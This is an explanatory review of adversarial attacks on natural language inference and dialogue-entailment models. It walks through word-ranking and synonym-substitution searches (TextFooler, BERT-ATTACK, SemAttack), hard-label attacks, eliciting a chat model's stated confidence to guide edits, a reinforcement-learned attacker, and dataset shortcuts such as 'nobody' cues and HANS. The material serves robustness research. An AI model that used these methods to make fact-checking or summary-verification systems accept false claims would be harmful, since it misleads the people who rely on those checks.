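# Adversarial attacks on natural language entailment and conversational inference, and the defences against them

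## What are entailment and conversational inference, and what counts as an attack on them?

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of judging whether one statement, called the hypothesis, follows from a text that is taken as given, called the premise. A system returns one of three labels: entailment if the premise makes the hypothesis true, contradiction if the premise makes it false, and neutral if the premise leaves the matter open. An adversarial attack on such a system is a deliberate change to the text, usually a small one, that makes the system give a wrong answer without changing the correct one.

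The two standard datasets for the task are the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI) and the Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MNLI). Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, built SNLI by showing crowdworkers a photo's caption without the photo and asking them to write one sentence per label. Their instructions used the caption "Two dogs are running through a field." It entails "There are animals outdoors" and contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch", because the dogs cannot run and sit at once. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral, since the caption gives neither the dogs' age nor their reason for running.

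"Follows" has a looser meaning here than in logic. The workers could use what they knew about the world, and some labels depend on a convention about whether the two sentences describe the same event. Bowman and colleagues discuss a premise that reports a boat sinking in the Pacific and a hypothesis that reports a boat sinking in the Atlantic. The pair is a contradiction if both sentences describe the same event and neutral if they don't. SNLI largely avoids this problem by tying both sentences to one scene.

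SNLI holds about 570,000 pairs, but all of its premises describe visual scenes. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MNLI to cover a wider range of text. It has 433,000 pairs from ten genres of American English, including fiction, government documents and telephone calls. Only five genres appear in the training data. The "matched" test set draws on those five and the "mismatched" set on the other five, so comparing a model's scores on the two sets shows how well it handles unfamiliar kinds of text.

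In both corpora, five people labelled each test pair, and the label that at least three of them chose became the official answer. All five agreed on only 58% of pairs in each corpus, and a single annotator matched the official label about 89% of the time. Some of the predictions counted as model errors therefore reflect disagreement among people. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) checked by hand 40 MNLI predictions from a large Llama model that didn't match the official label, and found some room for interpretation in every one.

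In practice, an entailment verdict is mostly a check inside a larger system. In fact verification, the premise is the evidence and the hypothesis is the claim. To check a summary, a system takes the source document as the premise and each sentence of the summary as a hypothesis, and flags whatever the source does not entail. A dialogue system can check a reply in the same way against the conversation so far or the document it should be based on. *Entailed Between the Lines* (Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues, 2025) lists factuality, summary evaluation and citation generation among the uses, and *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis, 2026) adds the detection of hallucinations, the unsupported statements that language models produce. A wrong verdict can lead the system to accept an unsupported statement or reject a supported one. The person who gains from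 the error may well control the wording, since anyone who spreads a false claim can choose how to phrase it.

### When the premise is a conversation

Conversation entailment is the task of deciding whether a hypothesis can be inferred from a dialogue of several turns. Zhang and Chai (2009) posed the problem in *What do We Know about Conversation Participants*, with 1,096 examples drawn from transcribed conversations. The hypotheses are about the speakers, and each answer is yes or no.

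A made-up exchange shows what dialogue adds. Ruth asks Omar, "Did your sister take the job in Leeds?" Omar says, "She did, and she starts on Monday." Ruth asks, "So will you both come to dinner on Tuesday?" Omar answers, "It's a four-hour drive for her."

A reader must keep track of the speakers to infer that Omar has a sister, because Ruth is the one who says "your sister". To infer that the sister starts a job on Monday, the reader must combine two turns, because Omar's line contains neither "sister" nor "job". The most useful conclusion, that the sister will probably miss the dinner, is not stated. The reader reaches it by assuming that Omar means his remark about the drive as an answer.

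Real transcripts are messier because a single statement can be split across turns. In an example from *Towards Conversation Entailment* (Zhang and Chai, 2010), a speaker describes her independent mother, who still drives her own car, the listener says "Yeah", and the speaker finishes with "at age eighty-three". A system has to join the two fragments across the interruption to infer that the mother, not the speaker, is eighty-three.

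Models trained on the standard datasets handle unstated meaning poorly. Havaldar and colleagues distinguished explicit entailments, which follow from the words and grammar, from implied ones, which also require something like world knowledge or a sense of how people talk. In one of their dialogues, Diane invites Sophie to a party and Sophie answers that she is too tired, which implies that she would rather not go. A language model they trained on SNLI recognised 94% of the explicit entailments but only 50% of the implied ones. The training data probably explains much of the gap, since they estimate that only 9% of the entailed hypotheses in SNLI, and 4% of those in MNLI, are implied. *DRInQ* (2026), a benchmark of implied meaning in conversation, found the opposite error in large language models, which often endorse a reading that is possible but stronger than the context supports.

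### Two kinds of model that give the verdict

A fine-tuned classifier starts as a pretrained encoder, a network such as BERT or RoBERTa that has learned general patterns of language from a large body of text. Developers add a small output layer with one score per label and continue training the model on labelled pairs from SNLI or MNLI. The finished model's only function is to take a premise and a hypothesis and return a probability for each of the three labels.

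A prompted large language model receives the task as written instructions, perhaps with a few solved examples, and its weights stay unchanged. Madaan and colleagues presented the premise and hypothesis with the labels as lettered options, and took as the verdict the letter the model gave the highest probability of coming next. A chat model can also write out its answer.

The classifiers score well on clean text. Dikaios and colleagues list published MNLI accuracies of 84.6% for the smaller BERT, 90.2% for RoBERTa and 91.1% for the large version of DeBERTa, a later encoder. *When Informal Text Breaks NLI* (2026) tested both kinds of model on MNLI. A fine-tuned RoBERTa-large scored 90.6%, against 82.6% for GPT-4o-mini and 65.6% for GPT-3.5, neither of which was given a solved example. Both GPT models are old and GPT-4o-mini is also small, so the gap is weak evidence about the best systems now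 available.

A prompted model's accuracy, whether or not it is under attack, depends on the prompt as well as the model. Madaan and colleagues found that their 2024 models, which had no instruction training, did badly on most NLI datasets without examples in the prompt, improved sharply with one and levelled off at around ten. Dikaios and colleagues report that when the prompt contains a single example, its label changes the accuracy of most of the small models they tried.

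Small classifiers still compete with large language models on some classification tasks. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) compared them with prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four datasets, none of them NLI, and found equal or better accuracy at much lower cost and delay. Closer to entailment, *Diagnosing Fine-Grained Inconsistency Classification in Financial Disclosure Text* (2026) tested models on sorting inconsistencies in company reports into eleven classes. A fine-tuned encoder with 300 million parameters got 61.9% right, and a prompted GPT-5.4 got 61.3%. Most published attacks on NLI target small classifiers of this sort, so the attack results are still relevant, but they may not apply to large language models.

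### What the attacker may do

A threat model specifies which text the attacker may edit, how far the edits may go, what the attacker learns from the victim model (the model under attack), and what counts as success.

Most attacks on NLI edit the hypothesis, and the edit can be as small as one character. In *RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a BERT classifier labelled one hypothesis as entailed with 92% confidence, then labelled it neutral with 58% confidence after the attack replaced the final full stop with the letter "g". TextFooler, the attack in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2020), replaces words with near-synonyms. When it changed "The child is at the beach" to "The youngster is at the shore", BERT's prediction moved from neutral to entailment. The attack in *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks* (Verma and Agarwal, 2024)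 puts a single word, such as "nobody" or "cats", in front of the hypothesis. An attacker could equally edit the premise, for example by planting text in a document that a fact-checking system will later retrieve.

Attacks limit their edits in several ways. Chen and colleagues set an edit budget K, the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the attack may alter in each input. Jin and colleagues instead require the altered text to stay above a minimum similarity to the original. *Adversarial Attacks and Defense for Conversation Entailment Task* (2024) swaps synonyms in hypotheses about a dialogue, and sets the share of words to swap, the number of candidate replacements for each word, and the lowest acceptable similarity between a word and its replacement. Its strongest attack swaps up to 90% of the words and accepts replacements with a similarity as low as 0.3. An attack with such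 loose limits can't be compared on accuracy alone with one that only changes a full stop.

Attackers can have three levels of access to a model. With white-box access, the attacker sees the model's gradients, which show how a small change at each point of the input would change the output. With soft-label access, the attacker can only submit text and read the class probabilities, but can still search methodically by checking whether each trial edit raises or lowers the model's confidence in the correct label. TextFooler and RL-ATTACK both work this way. With hard-label access, which is what many users of a commercial chat model have, the attacker sees only the final answer, so most trial edits give the attacker no new information. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (2026) cites HQA-Attack, LimeAttack and half a dozen other methods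 for this setting.

An attack can combine different levels of access. Verma and Agarwal used white-box access to an older NLI model to find the words they inserted, then tested those words on ELECTRA, a relative of BERT, without using its internals. An attacker who can train or download a substitute model therefore needs much less access to the real target.

Most of this work studies untargeted attacks, which succeed if the model predicts any wrong label. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model predicts the label the attacker chose, such as entailment for a false claim. Targeted attacks are harder, but often closer to what a real adversary would want.

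All of this makes sense only if the edit is label-preserving, meaning that the correct answer is still the same afterwards. Change "There are animals outdoors" to "There are animals indoors" and a model that switches from entailment to contradiction has done its job. Jin and colleagues define a valid adversarial example by two conditions:

F(X_adv) ≠ F(X) and Sim(X_adv, X) ≥ ε

Here F is the model's prediction, X the original text, X_adv the altered text, Sim a similarity score between 0 and 1, and ε the threshold. The conditions use high similarity in place of a direct check that the correct answer is unchanged, which is imperfect. When people labelled original and altered SNLI sentences, the two labels agreed in 85% of cases.

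### How to measure an attack

Let N be the number of test pairs, C the number the model gets right before the attack, and A the number it still gets right afterwards. Suppose a model answers 180 of 200 pairs correctly before the attack and 45 after it.

| Measure | Formula | Worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | C / N | 180 / 200 = 90% |
| Accuracy under attack | A / N | 45 / 200 = 22.5% |
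| Attack success rate | (C − A) / C | 135 / 180 = 75% |

The third formula assumes that the attacker does not edit the 20 pairs the model already gets wrong, because an edit could accidentally turn a wrong answer into a right one and distort the count.

An attack's success rate can mislead when reported alone. Suppose an attack lowers one model's accuracy from 90% to 42% and another's from 80% to 40%. Its success rate is 53% against the first and 50% against the second, so the second model looks more robust, although it is less accurate both with and without the attack. A defence that lowers clean accuracy can look better than it is for the same reason, so any success rate should be reported with both accuracies.

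Papers also word their definitions differently. Jin and colleagues describe their success rate as wrong predictions divided by all adversarial examples, but their figures still fit the formula above. An older SNLI model's accuracy fell from 84.3% to 3.5%, which gives the 95.8% success rate they report. Chen and colleagues define accuracy under attack as the share of adversarial documents that still get the correct label. If an attacker makes such documents only from pairs that the model first got right, the example in the table gives 45 out of 180, or 25%, rather than 22.5%.

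Three further measures describe how many queries the attack needed and how much it changed the text. The query count is the average number of times the attacker queries the victim model per example. It matters when a service charges per call or might detect a burst of near-identical requests. Chen and colleagues first train their attacker against a victim model, and their count excludes the queries used in that training. The share of words changed is the number of altered words divided by the length of the text. Sentence-embedding similarity uses a second model, most often Google's Universal Sentence Encoder, to turn the original and altered texts into vectors u and v, and takes the cosine of the angle between them, u·v / (|u||v|). A value near 1 means that the encoder gives the two texts similar vectors.

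TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy on SNLI from 89.4% to 4.0%, a success rate of 95.5% by the formula above. It used 60 queries per example and changed 18.5% of the words. The text under attack averages eight words, so that share amounts to one or two words, whereas in a film review it would be dozens. The encoder's average similarity score was only 0.45, but human judges, who scored each pair as similar (1), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0), gave the altered sentences an average of 0.86. Jin and colleagues note that the encoder's score becomes steadier only above about ten words, and most SNLI hypotheses are shorter than that.

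## How does an attacker find the few words or characters that flip a verdict?

An eight-word hypothesis with 50 possible substitutes for each word has 51⁸ versions, or about 46 trillion, so no attacker can try them all. Someone attacking an image classifier can follow the model's gradient because a pixel can change by any small amount, but no word lies halfway between "beach" and "shore". Most attacks on text therefore use a faster, two-step search. The attacker finds the words the verdict depends on most, then replaces them one at a time until the label changes.

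### Ranking the words and replacing them

To rank the words, the attacker deletes each one in turn and queries the victim model again. The importance of a word t is the fall in the probability of the correct label:

I(t) = C(y | x) − C(y | x without t)

TextFooler, the attack by Jin and colleagues, ranks each word by how much the victim model's probability for the correct label falls when that word is deleted. If the deletion alone changes the prediction, TextFooler adds the rise in the new label's probability to the word's score. It then removes common function words such as "the" and "when" from the ranking, because replacing them tends to break the grammar. An attacker with white-box access can use gradients to find the important words instead of deleting words.

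Consider a made-up pair in the style of SNLI. The premise is "A man in a red jacket is repairing a bicycle outside a shop" and the hypothesis is "A man is fixing a bike". The victim model correctly predicts entailment with a probability of 0.94. The attacker deletes each word of the hypothesis and gets these results (all the probabilities are invented):

| Deleted word | Probability of entailment | I(t) |
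|---|---|---|
| fixing | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| bike | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| man | 0.81 | 0.13 |
| is | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| A (first word) | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| a (before "bike") | 0.93 | 0.01 |

The attacker starts with "fixing" and tries three substitutes. "Repairing" raises the probability of entailment to 0.96, since the same word is in the premise. "Restoring" lowers it to 0.78 and "mending" to 0.71. None of them changes the label, so the attacker keeps "mending", which lowered the probability most, and moves on to "bike". "Bicycle" gives a probability of 0.83. "Cycle" lowers it to 0.38 and raises neutral to 0.57, which flips the verdict to neutral. "Motorbike" also flips it, to contradiction.

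When several candidates succeed, TextFooler picks the one whose sentence a sentence encoder rates most similar to the original. If that is "cycle", the attack ends with "A man is mending a cycle" after 13 queries: one for the original pair, six for the deletions and six for the substitutes. If "motorbike" had been rated most similar, the attacker would have recorded a success even though the model's new answer was correct.

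The search is greedy, meaning it keeps the best change found so far and never goes back to an earlier word, so it can miss two substitutions that only work together. But the number of queries grows roughly in line with the length of the text, at between two and eight per word in Jin and colleagues' tests.

TextFooler's success comes mostly from ranking the words before changing them. When Jin and colleagues made it choose words at random but change the same share of them, BERT still got 59.2% of SNLI pairs right, compared with 4.0% under the ranked attack. A typical SNLI verdict therefore seems to depend on one or two words, and an attacker who finds them needs only ordinary synonyms to flip it.

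TextFooler's original results on entailment are now mainly of historical interest, but they still serve as a baseline for later attacks. The table gives the accuracy in percent before and after the attack, on 1,000 test examples per dataset. InferSent and ESIM are neural networks from before BERT.

| Victim model | SNLI | MNLI matched | MNLI mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| InferSent | 84.3 → 3.5 | 70.9 → 6.7 | 69.6 → 6.9 |
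| ESIM | 86.5 → 5.1 | 77.6 → 7.7 | 75.8 → 7.3 |
| BERT | 89.4 → 4.0 | 85.1 → 9.6 | 82.1 → 8.3 |

BERT was clearly the best model on clean text, but under attack it was only slightly better than the others on MNLI and no better on SNLI. TextFooler also improved on earlier attacks. Against InferSent on SNLI, it succeeded 95.8% of the time and changed 18% of the words, while an earlier method by Alzantot and colleagues succeeded 70% of the time and changed 23%.

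Sentences altered to fool one model sometimes fool others too, but they lower accuracy much less than an attack that queries the target itself. When Jin and colleagues tested the other two models on the SNLI sentences that had fooled BERT, InferSent got 58.2% right and ESIM got 54.6%. BERT got 67.7% right on the sentences that had fooled InferSent.

### Where the replacements come from

Many attacks use this search or a close variant, but they take their candidate words from different sources. The source affects how natural the edited sentence sounds and how often its meaning changes.

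TextFooler finds replacement words using word vectors, lists of numbers that are similar for words with similar uses. Opposites such as "hot" and "cold" occur in similar sentences, so some of them end up close together in ordinary word vectors. TextFooler therefore uses counter-fitted vectors, which their developers adjusted to bring synonyms together and push opposites apart. For each word, it takes up to 50 neighbours with a cosine similarity above 0.7, then discards any that have a different part of speech or would make the whole sentence too unlike the original.

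The substitutions that pass these filters can still be clumsy. In one SNLI pair, the premise describes two boys in blue soccer uniforms washing their hands, and the hypothesis "The boys are in band uniforms" contradicts it. TextFooler changed "uniforms" to "garment", and BERT switched to entailment. "Band garment" is awkward English, but a reader can still see that it doesn't mean soccer clothes. The check on sentence similarity weakens the attack only slightly. BERT's accuracy under attack on SNLI was 4.0% with the check and 3.6% without it.

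A word's list of neighbours is the same in every sentence. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) instead takes candidates from BERT, a masked language model, which is a network trained to fill in hidden words from the words around them. It then uses those candidates to attack classifiers that are themselves built on BERT. The candidates suit the grammar and topic of the sentence, so the result is fluent. But a word can fit the sentence and still mean the opposite of the original, as when "asleep" replaces "awake" in "The dog is awake".

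Wang, Xu and colleagues (2022) report in *SemAttack* that BERT-ATTACK turned some words into their antonyms, and they suspect that its large pool of 48 candidates per position was the cause. The similarity check does little to prevent this on entailment data because its threshold is so low. A comment in the code of TextAttack, a software library of published attacks, quotes an account of BERT-ATTACK's settings in which the minimum sentence similarity was between 0 and 0.2 for datasets like MNLI, compared with 0.4 to 0.7 for long film reviews.

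WordNet, a database that groups words into sets of synonyms, is a more conservative source of substitutes. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) presented a synonym-substitution attack known as PWWS, and TextAttack's version of it takes the synonyms from WordNet. PWWS also ranks words differently, using a score that combines a word's saliency, which is how strongly the prediction depends on that word, with the change in probability that a synonym would cause. The attacker therefore doesn't waste effort on an important word that has no useful synonym. Ren and colleagues developed the method for text classification, not entailment.

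Even WordNet's synonyms need filtering, because one spelling can have several meanings. Those for "use" include "exploitation" (the noun) and "practice" (the verb). Wang and colleagues kept only synonyms with the most frequent part of speech. They also left out WordNet's broader and narrower terms, which would have allowed odd swaps such as "rank" for "fifth".

Other attacks misspell words. TextBugger, an attack from 2018, deletes or swaps letters, inserts spaces, or substitutes look-alike characters, so "foolish" can become "fo0lish", with a zero. People can usually still understand the word, but a model like BERT splits an unfamiliar string into fragments that may carry little of the original word's meaning.

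Wang and colleagues compared several of these sources under the same search. Their attack, SemAttack, can use TextBugger's typo method, WordNet, a set of neighbours derived from BERT, or all three. They built the BERT neighbours by collecting up to 100 Wikipedia sentences for each of about 22,000 words and recording the vector that BERT computed for the word in each sentence. A word can therefore have different neighbours in different contexts. "Experienced" is close to "skilled" in a sentence about sales staff, and close to "encountered" in a complaint about a shop.

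SemAttack doesn't test words one at a time. It has white-box access, and adds an adjustment e* to the vectors that represent the input words inside the model. It then uses the gradient to make this quantity small:

‖e*‖ + c · g(x′)

The term ‖e*‖ is the size of the adjustment, g(x′) falls as the altered input x′ gets closer to a wrong label, and c sets the balance between them. After each step, the attack replaces every word with the permitted candidate nearest to its adjusted vector. Most adjustments are too small to reach a different word, so most words stay the same.

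The next table gives SemAttack's results for editing SNLI hypotheses to fool a BERT classifier with a clean accuracy of 82.9%. Success is the share of altered sentences that the classifier labelled wrongly. In the targeted attack, the wrong label had to be entailment for neutral and contradictory pairs, and contradiction for entailed ones.

| Source of candidates | Average candidates per word | Untargeted success | Targeted success |
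|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 5.0 | 21.2% | 10.2% |
| WordNet | 2.4 | 53.8% | 23.2% |
| BERT neighbours | 4.5 | 90.2% | 69.7% |
| All three | 11.9 | 92.6% | 72.6% |

The BERT neighbours did far better than the typos despite offering slightly fewer candidates per word, so the number of candidates doesn't explain the gap. Part of the gap may exist because candidates derived from BERT are well suited to attacking BERT. The ranking of sources also depends on the model being attacked. Against an LSTM with self-attention, an older type of network, typos succeeded more often than WordNet synonyms (53.8% against 40.7%).

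The premise was harder to attack than the hypothesis. Using all three sources, SemAttack succeeded against BERT 72.7% of the time when it could edit only the premise and 92.6% when it could edit only the hypothesis. Results from attacks on the hypothesis, the usual target, may therefore overstate the threat from text planted in a source document.

SemAttack's advantage also depended on access to gradients. To imitate an attacker who sees only probabilities, Wang and colleagues trained a substitute model on the victim's outputs, attacked the substitute, and tried the resulting sentences on the victim. SemAttack's success rate against BERT fell to 63.9%, compared with 73.2% for TextFooler and 88.9% for BERT-ATTACK, which both query the victim directly.

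Wang and colleagues also tried the sentences they had made for BERT on other models, without querying those models to adapt the sentences. The sentences with typos transferred best, fooling the largest version of DeBERTa 90.5% of the time, although typos fooled BERT itself only 21.2% of the time. The transfer figure is probably higher because they passed on only the sentences that had already fooled BERT, which for typos would be a small and unusually effective selection.

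### When the attacker sees only the answer

Ranking words by I(t) requires probabilities, which an attacker with hard-label access doesn't have.

Hard-label attacks work backwards from a sentence that already flips the label. *Confidence Elicitation* (Formento, Foo and Ng, 2025) describes two of them. SSPAttack first replaces many words at once until the label flips, which badly distorts the sentence. It then restores as many of the original words as it can and swaps the remaining substitutes for closer synonyms, repeatedly querying the model to check that the label is still wrong. TextHoaxer starts the same way, then represents all its substitutions as a matrix of differences between word vectors. It optimises that matrix to bring the sentence closer to the original, with a constraint that limits how many words differ.

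Hard-label attacks take many queries. Chen and colleagues list results for four such attacks on BERT, each with 1,000 queries, far more than the 60 to 86 that TextFooler needed on average. All four left BERT with exactly the same accuracy on each dataset (1.3% on SNLI, 2.9% on matched MNLI and 1.7% on mismatched MNLI). They differed only in how much of the text they changed and how similar it stayed to the original. One would expect this if the heavy replacement at the start decides whether an attack succeeds, and the later steps only repair the sentence.

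If the target is a language model that answers in free text, the attacker can also ask it how confident it is. For each trial edit, Formento and colleagues first prompted the model for several guesses at the answer, 20 on two of their datasets and 6 on the third. In a second prompt, they asked it to rate its confidence in each guess on a five-step scale from "Highest" (5 points) to "Lowest" (1 point). They then added up the points for each possible answer and used its share of the total as its probability. If the model guesses "yes" five times with high confidence (4 points each) and "no" once with low confidence (2 points), "yes" gets 20 of the 22 points, or a probability of about 0.9, ignoring some small constants in their formula.

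The attack then runs an ordinary greedy search. It randomly selects up to five words, tries synonyms from the counter-fitted vectors, and keeps a substitution if it lowers the estimated probability of the current answer. The table compares its success rates with SSPAttack's on two small instruction-trained models.

| Dataset | Llama 3 8B: SSPAttack | Llama 3 8B: stated confidence | Mistral 7B: SSPAttack | Mistral 7B: stated confidence |
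|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 9.7% | 19.7% | 14.1% | 17.9% |
| AG-News (topic of news items) | 26.7% | 30.7% | 20.0% | 38.3% |
| StrategyQA (yes/no questions that need several steps) | 29.7% | 45.7% | 31.0% | 39.3% |

On Llama, a successful attack on a film review took about 26 queries on average, compared with 83 for SSPAttack. Formento and colleagues also ranked words by deleting each one and measuring the change in the model's stated confidence. This uses the formula for I(t), with that confidence as an estimate of the true probability. The ranking raised the success rate against Llama from 19.7% to 28.3% on film reviews but made almost no difference on StrategyQA. The method also worked on GPT-4o, though less often on film reviews (14.6%) and news items (9.2%), where SSPAttack's success rates were 5.3% and 1.1%.

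None of these datasets tests entailment. Formento and colleagues used RTE, a small entailment benchmark, only to check whether the models' stated confidence matched their accuracy. The average gap between the two was 0.26 for Llama and 0.30 for Mistral, compared with 0.05 to 0.15 on the datasets they attacked, so an attacker would have a less reliable signal on entailment. That might not matter much, because the search uses only whether confidence went up or down. The attack succeeded most often on StrategyQA, even though Llama's stated confidence there was a poor guide to which of its answers were right. Llama's clean accuracy on those yes/no questions was only about 60%, so many of its answers may have been easy to flip.

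The success rates are much lower than those against BERT, but the language models aren't necessarily more robust, because Formento and colleagues accepted only edits that kept a sentence similarity of at least 0.84, a far stricter limit than BERT-ATTACK's on MNLI. Their results suggest that a provider can't rely on hiding probabilities to protect a model that will state its confidence when asked.

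### Training an attacker against its victim

The word-substitution attacks described so far draw candidate replacements from the same source, whichever model they target. RL-ATTACK, by Chen and colleagues, instead trains a network to propose replacements that work on a particular model. It uses reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each and becomes more likely to repeat those that received the highest rewards.

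The attacker's network is a BERT masked language model with 109.5 million parameters, of which only about 0.6 million are trainable. Chen and colleagues freeze the part that reads the sentence and train only the part that turns its output into suggested tokens. In training, the attacker picks random positions in a premise and hypothesis, samples a replacement for each, and submits the altered pair to the victim model. The reward has two parts:

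r = α · [C(y | x) − C(y | x′)] + (1 − α) · Sim(x′, x)

The bracketed term is the fall in the victim model's confidence in the correct label y when x′ replaces x. Sim is the similarity between the two texts, as measured by the Universal Sentence Encoder, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of each term. The stray "g" moved BERT from 92% entailment to 58% neutral, which left at most 42% for entailment, so the bracketed term was at least 0.50.

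The training objective is the expected reward over all training pairs and all the replacements that the network might propose. Chen and colleagues increase it with a policy gradient, which they estimate from a batch of b pairs:

∇R ≈ (1/b) Σᵢ Σⱼ r(x′ᵢ, xᵢ) · ∇ log A(t′ᵢⱼ | xᵢ)

A(t′ᵢⱼ | xᵢ) is the probability that the attacker's network proposes the token t′ᵢⱼ at position j of pair i. A step in this direction raises a token's probability in proportion to the reward that followed it, or lowers the probability if the reward was negative. The only gradient in the formula is that of the attacker's own network. The attacker needs just the victim's output probabilities (soft-label access), even in training.

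At test time the attack goes back to the two-step search. It ranks the tokens by I(t), takes the network's 40 best suggestions for each of the top three, and tries them greedily. It now edits only the hypothesis, to keep the results comparable with earlier work. Chen and colleagues report the following accuracies for BERT classifiers under attack. The untrained attacker is the same network and search before any reinforcement learning.

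| Attack | SNLI | MNLI matched | MNLI mismatched | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-ATTACK, trained | 2.03% | 0.90% | 0.80% | 13–16 |
| RL-ATTACK, untrained | 5.73% | 3.00% | 2.10% | 14–32 |
| TextFooler | 4.00% | 9.60% | 8.30% | 60–86 |
| SSPAttack (hard-label) | 1.30% | 2.90% | 1.70% | 1,000 |

Training the attacker clearly helped, but the untrained attacker did most of the damage. Chen and colleagues don't report their classifiers' clean accuracy. If it was close to the 89.4% that Jin and colleagues measured for BERT on SNLI, the untrained attacker lowered accuracy by about 84 percentage points, and training lowered it by less than four more. On matched MNLI, training didn't reduce the number of queries. The trained attacker needed 15 on average and the untrained one needed 14.

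The comparison with earlier attacks is also rough. The TextFooler figures come from the 2020 paper, so they are for a different copy of BERT. BERT-ATTACK and the untrained attacker are both listed with an SNLI accuracy of 5.73%, and the match may be a copying error. On MNLI, where their figures differ, BERT-ATTACK reduced accuracy to 7.9% and 7.0%.

RL-ATTACK also changes a smaller share of the text on SNLI, 5.1% of the tokens compared with TextFooler's 18.5% of the words, but the difference probably comes from how length was counted. A successful attack has to change at least one token, and SNLI hypotheses average only seven or eight words, so one change is more than 12% of an average hypothesis. A figure near 5% makes sense if the length includes the premise, which adds about 13 words. RL-ATTACK's higher similarity scores, 0.65 on SNLI against 0.45 for TextFooler, would also be inflated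 if the encoder compared whole pairs, because the unchanged premise would make any two versions look alike.

The more serious reservation is that the attacker got no reward for preserving the sentence's meaning. For every NLI experiment, Chen and colleagues set α to 1, which multiplies the similarity term by zero. They had tried many training settings without finding one that was notably stronger. The attacker also had no synonym list or grammar check, so its only limit was three positions, where it could propose any of the roughly 30,000 tokens in BERT's vocabulary. Three tokens can be more than a third of an SNLI hypothesis. A stray "g" at the end of a sentence is harmless, but the same procedure could just as easily change the correct answer. The figures near 1% and 2% are therefore a fine-tuned BERT's accuracy against edits that may or may not keep the label. The experiment didn't include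 prompted language models, so the figures don't measure how well those models judge entailment.

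## How do crafted sentences exploit the shortcuts that models have learned?

Word-substitution attacks search each sentence for the few words that one model depends on. An attacker who knows a weakness that many models share can skip most of that search and write a sentence that exploits it. Many of these weaknesses are shortcuts, surface features that predict the label in the training data without any inference from the premise. If nearly every training hypothesis that contains "nobody" is a contradiction, a model can learn to answer "contradiction" whenever the word appears. It will answer most test pairs from the same source correctly, but an attacker can fool it by putting "nobody" into a pair with a different label.

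### How label cues get into the training data

The simplest way to find shortcuts is to hide the premise. A classifier that sees only the hypothesis can't judge what follows from the premise, so one might expect it to do no better than always giving the most common label. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a version of InferSent on hypotheses alone. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, did the same with fastText, a simple classifier that looks only at which words and short sequences occur. Both classifiers did far better than the most common label (accuracy in percent):

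| Dataset | Most common label | fastText, hypothesis only | InferSent, hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3 | 67.0 | 69.0 |
| MNLI matched | 35.4 | 53.9 | 55.5 |
| MNLI mismatched | 35.2 | 52.3 | 55.2 |

Poliak and colleagues tried ten datasets, and on six the classifier was more accurate than always guessing the most common label. The relative gains were largest on SNLI and MNLI, where crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses on request. There was no gain on SICK, where rules produced the sentences and people only judged the pairs.

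Some of the signal is ordinary knowledge. One dataset asks whether a participant in an event was sentient, and a classifier can learn that experts are sentient and campaigns aren't. In another, the classifier apparently learned that hypotheses that don't follow from the premise are more often ungrammatical.

In SNLI and MNLI, the cues come from the habits of workers who had to write many hypotheses quickly. Gururangan and colleagues give a typical set from SNLI, written for the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." The worker made the details vaguer for entailment ("at least three people"), added a purpose for neutral ("to help provide for her family"), and used a negation for contradiction ("not taking money"). The running-dogs example in SNLI's instructions may have encouraged some of this. Its entailed sentence mentions animals outdoors, and "animal"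 and "outdoors" are among the five words most strongly associated with entailment in SNLI. Its neutral sentence adds a purpose, and purpose clauses are a sign of neutral.

Poliak and colleagues measured how much a word w gives away about a label l by counting:

p(l | w) = count(w, l) / count(w)

In a dataset with three equally common labels, an uninformative word would score about 0.33 for each. "Nobody" scored 1.00 for contradiction because all 52 of its occurrences were in contradictory hypotheses. "Sleeping" occurred 108 times and scored 0.88 for contradiction. Most SNLI premises describe people doing something, so a worker can contradict almost any of them by writing that the person is asleep. "Cat" scored 0.84, probably because many photos show dogs.

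Length and word overlap are cues too. In SNLI, 60% of entailed hypotheses have seven tokens or fewer, while half of the hypotheses with at least twelve are neutral. Workers seem to have made many entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses used only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

A model that sees the premise might not rely on cues in the hypothesis. To test this, Gururangan and colleagues split the test sets into "easy" pairs, which fastText classified correctly from the hypothesis alone, and "hard" pairs, which it got wrong. DIIN, the best of three models given both sentences, scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. On matched MNLI, it scored 87.6% and 64.1%. The gap suggests that the models used the cues, although some pairs may be hard for other reasons. The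 scores on hard pairs are still about twice chance, so the models must also have used the premise.

Removing the easy pairs from the training data can create new shortcuts. If developers delete every contradiction that contains "no", the remaining pairs with that word will all be entailed or neutral, and the word will become a cue for those labels.

### Sentences that reuse the premise's words

Stronger evidence comes from sentences where a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built a test set called HANS around three assumptions that a model might make about word overlap. In each example below, the assumption would lead a model to predict entailment, but the hypothesis doesn't follow from the premise.

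| The model assumes that a premise entails | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| any sentence made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| any complete clause or phrase inside it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

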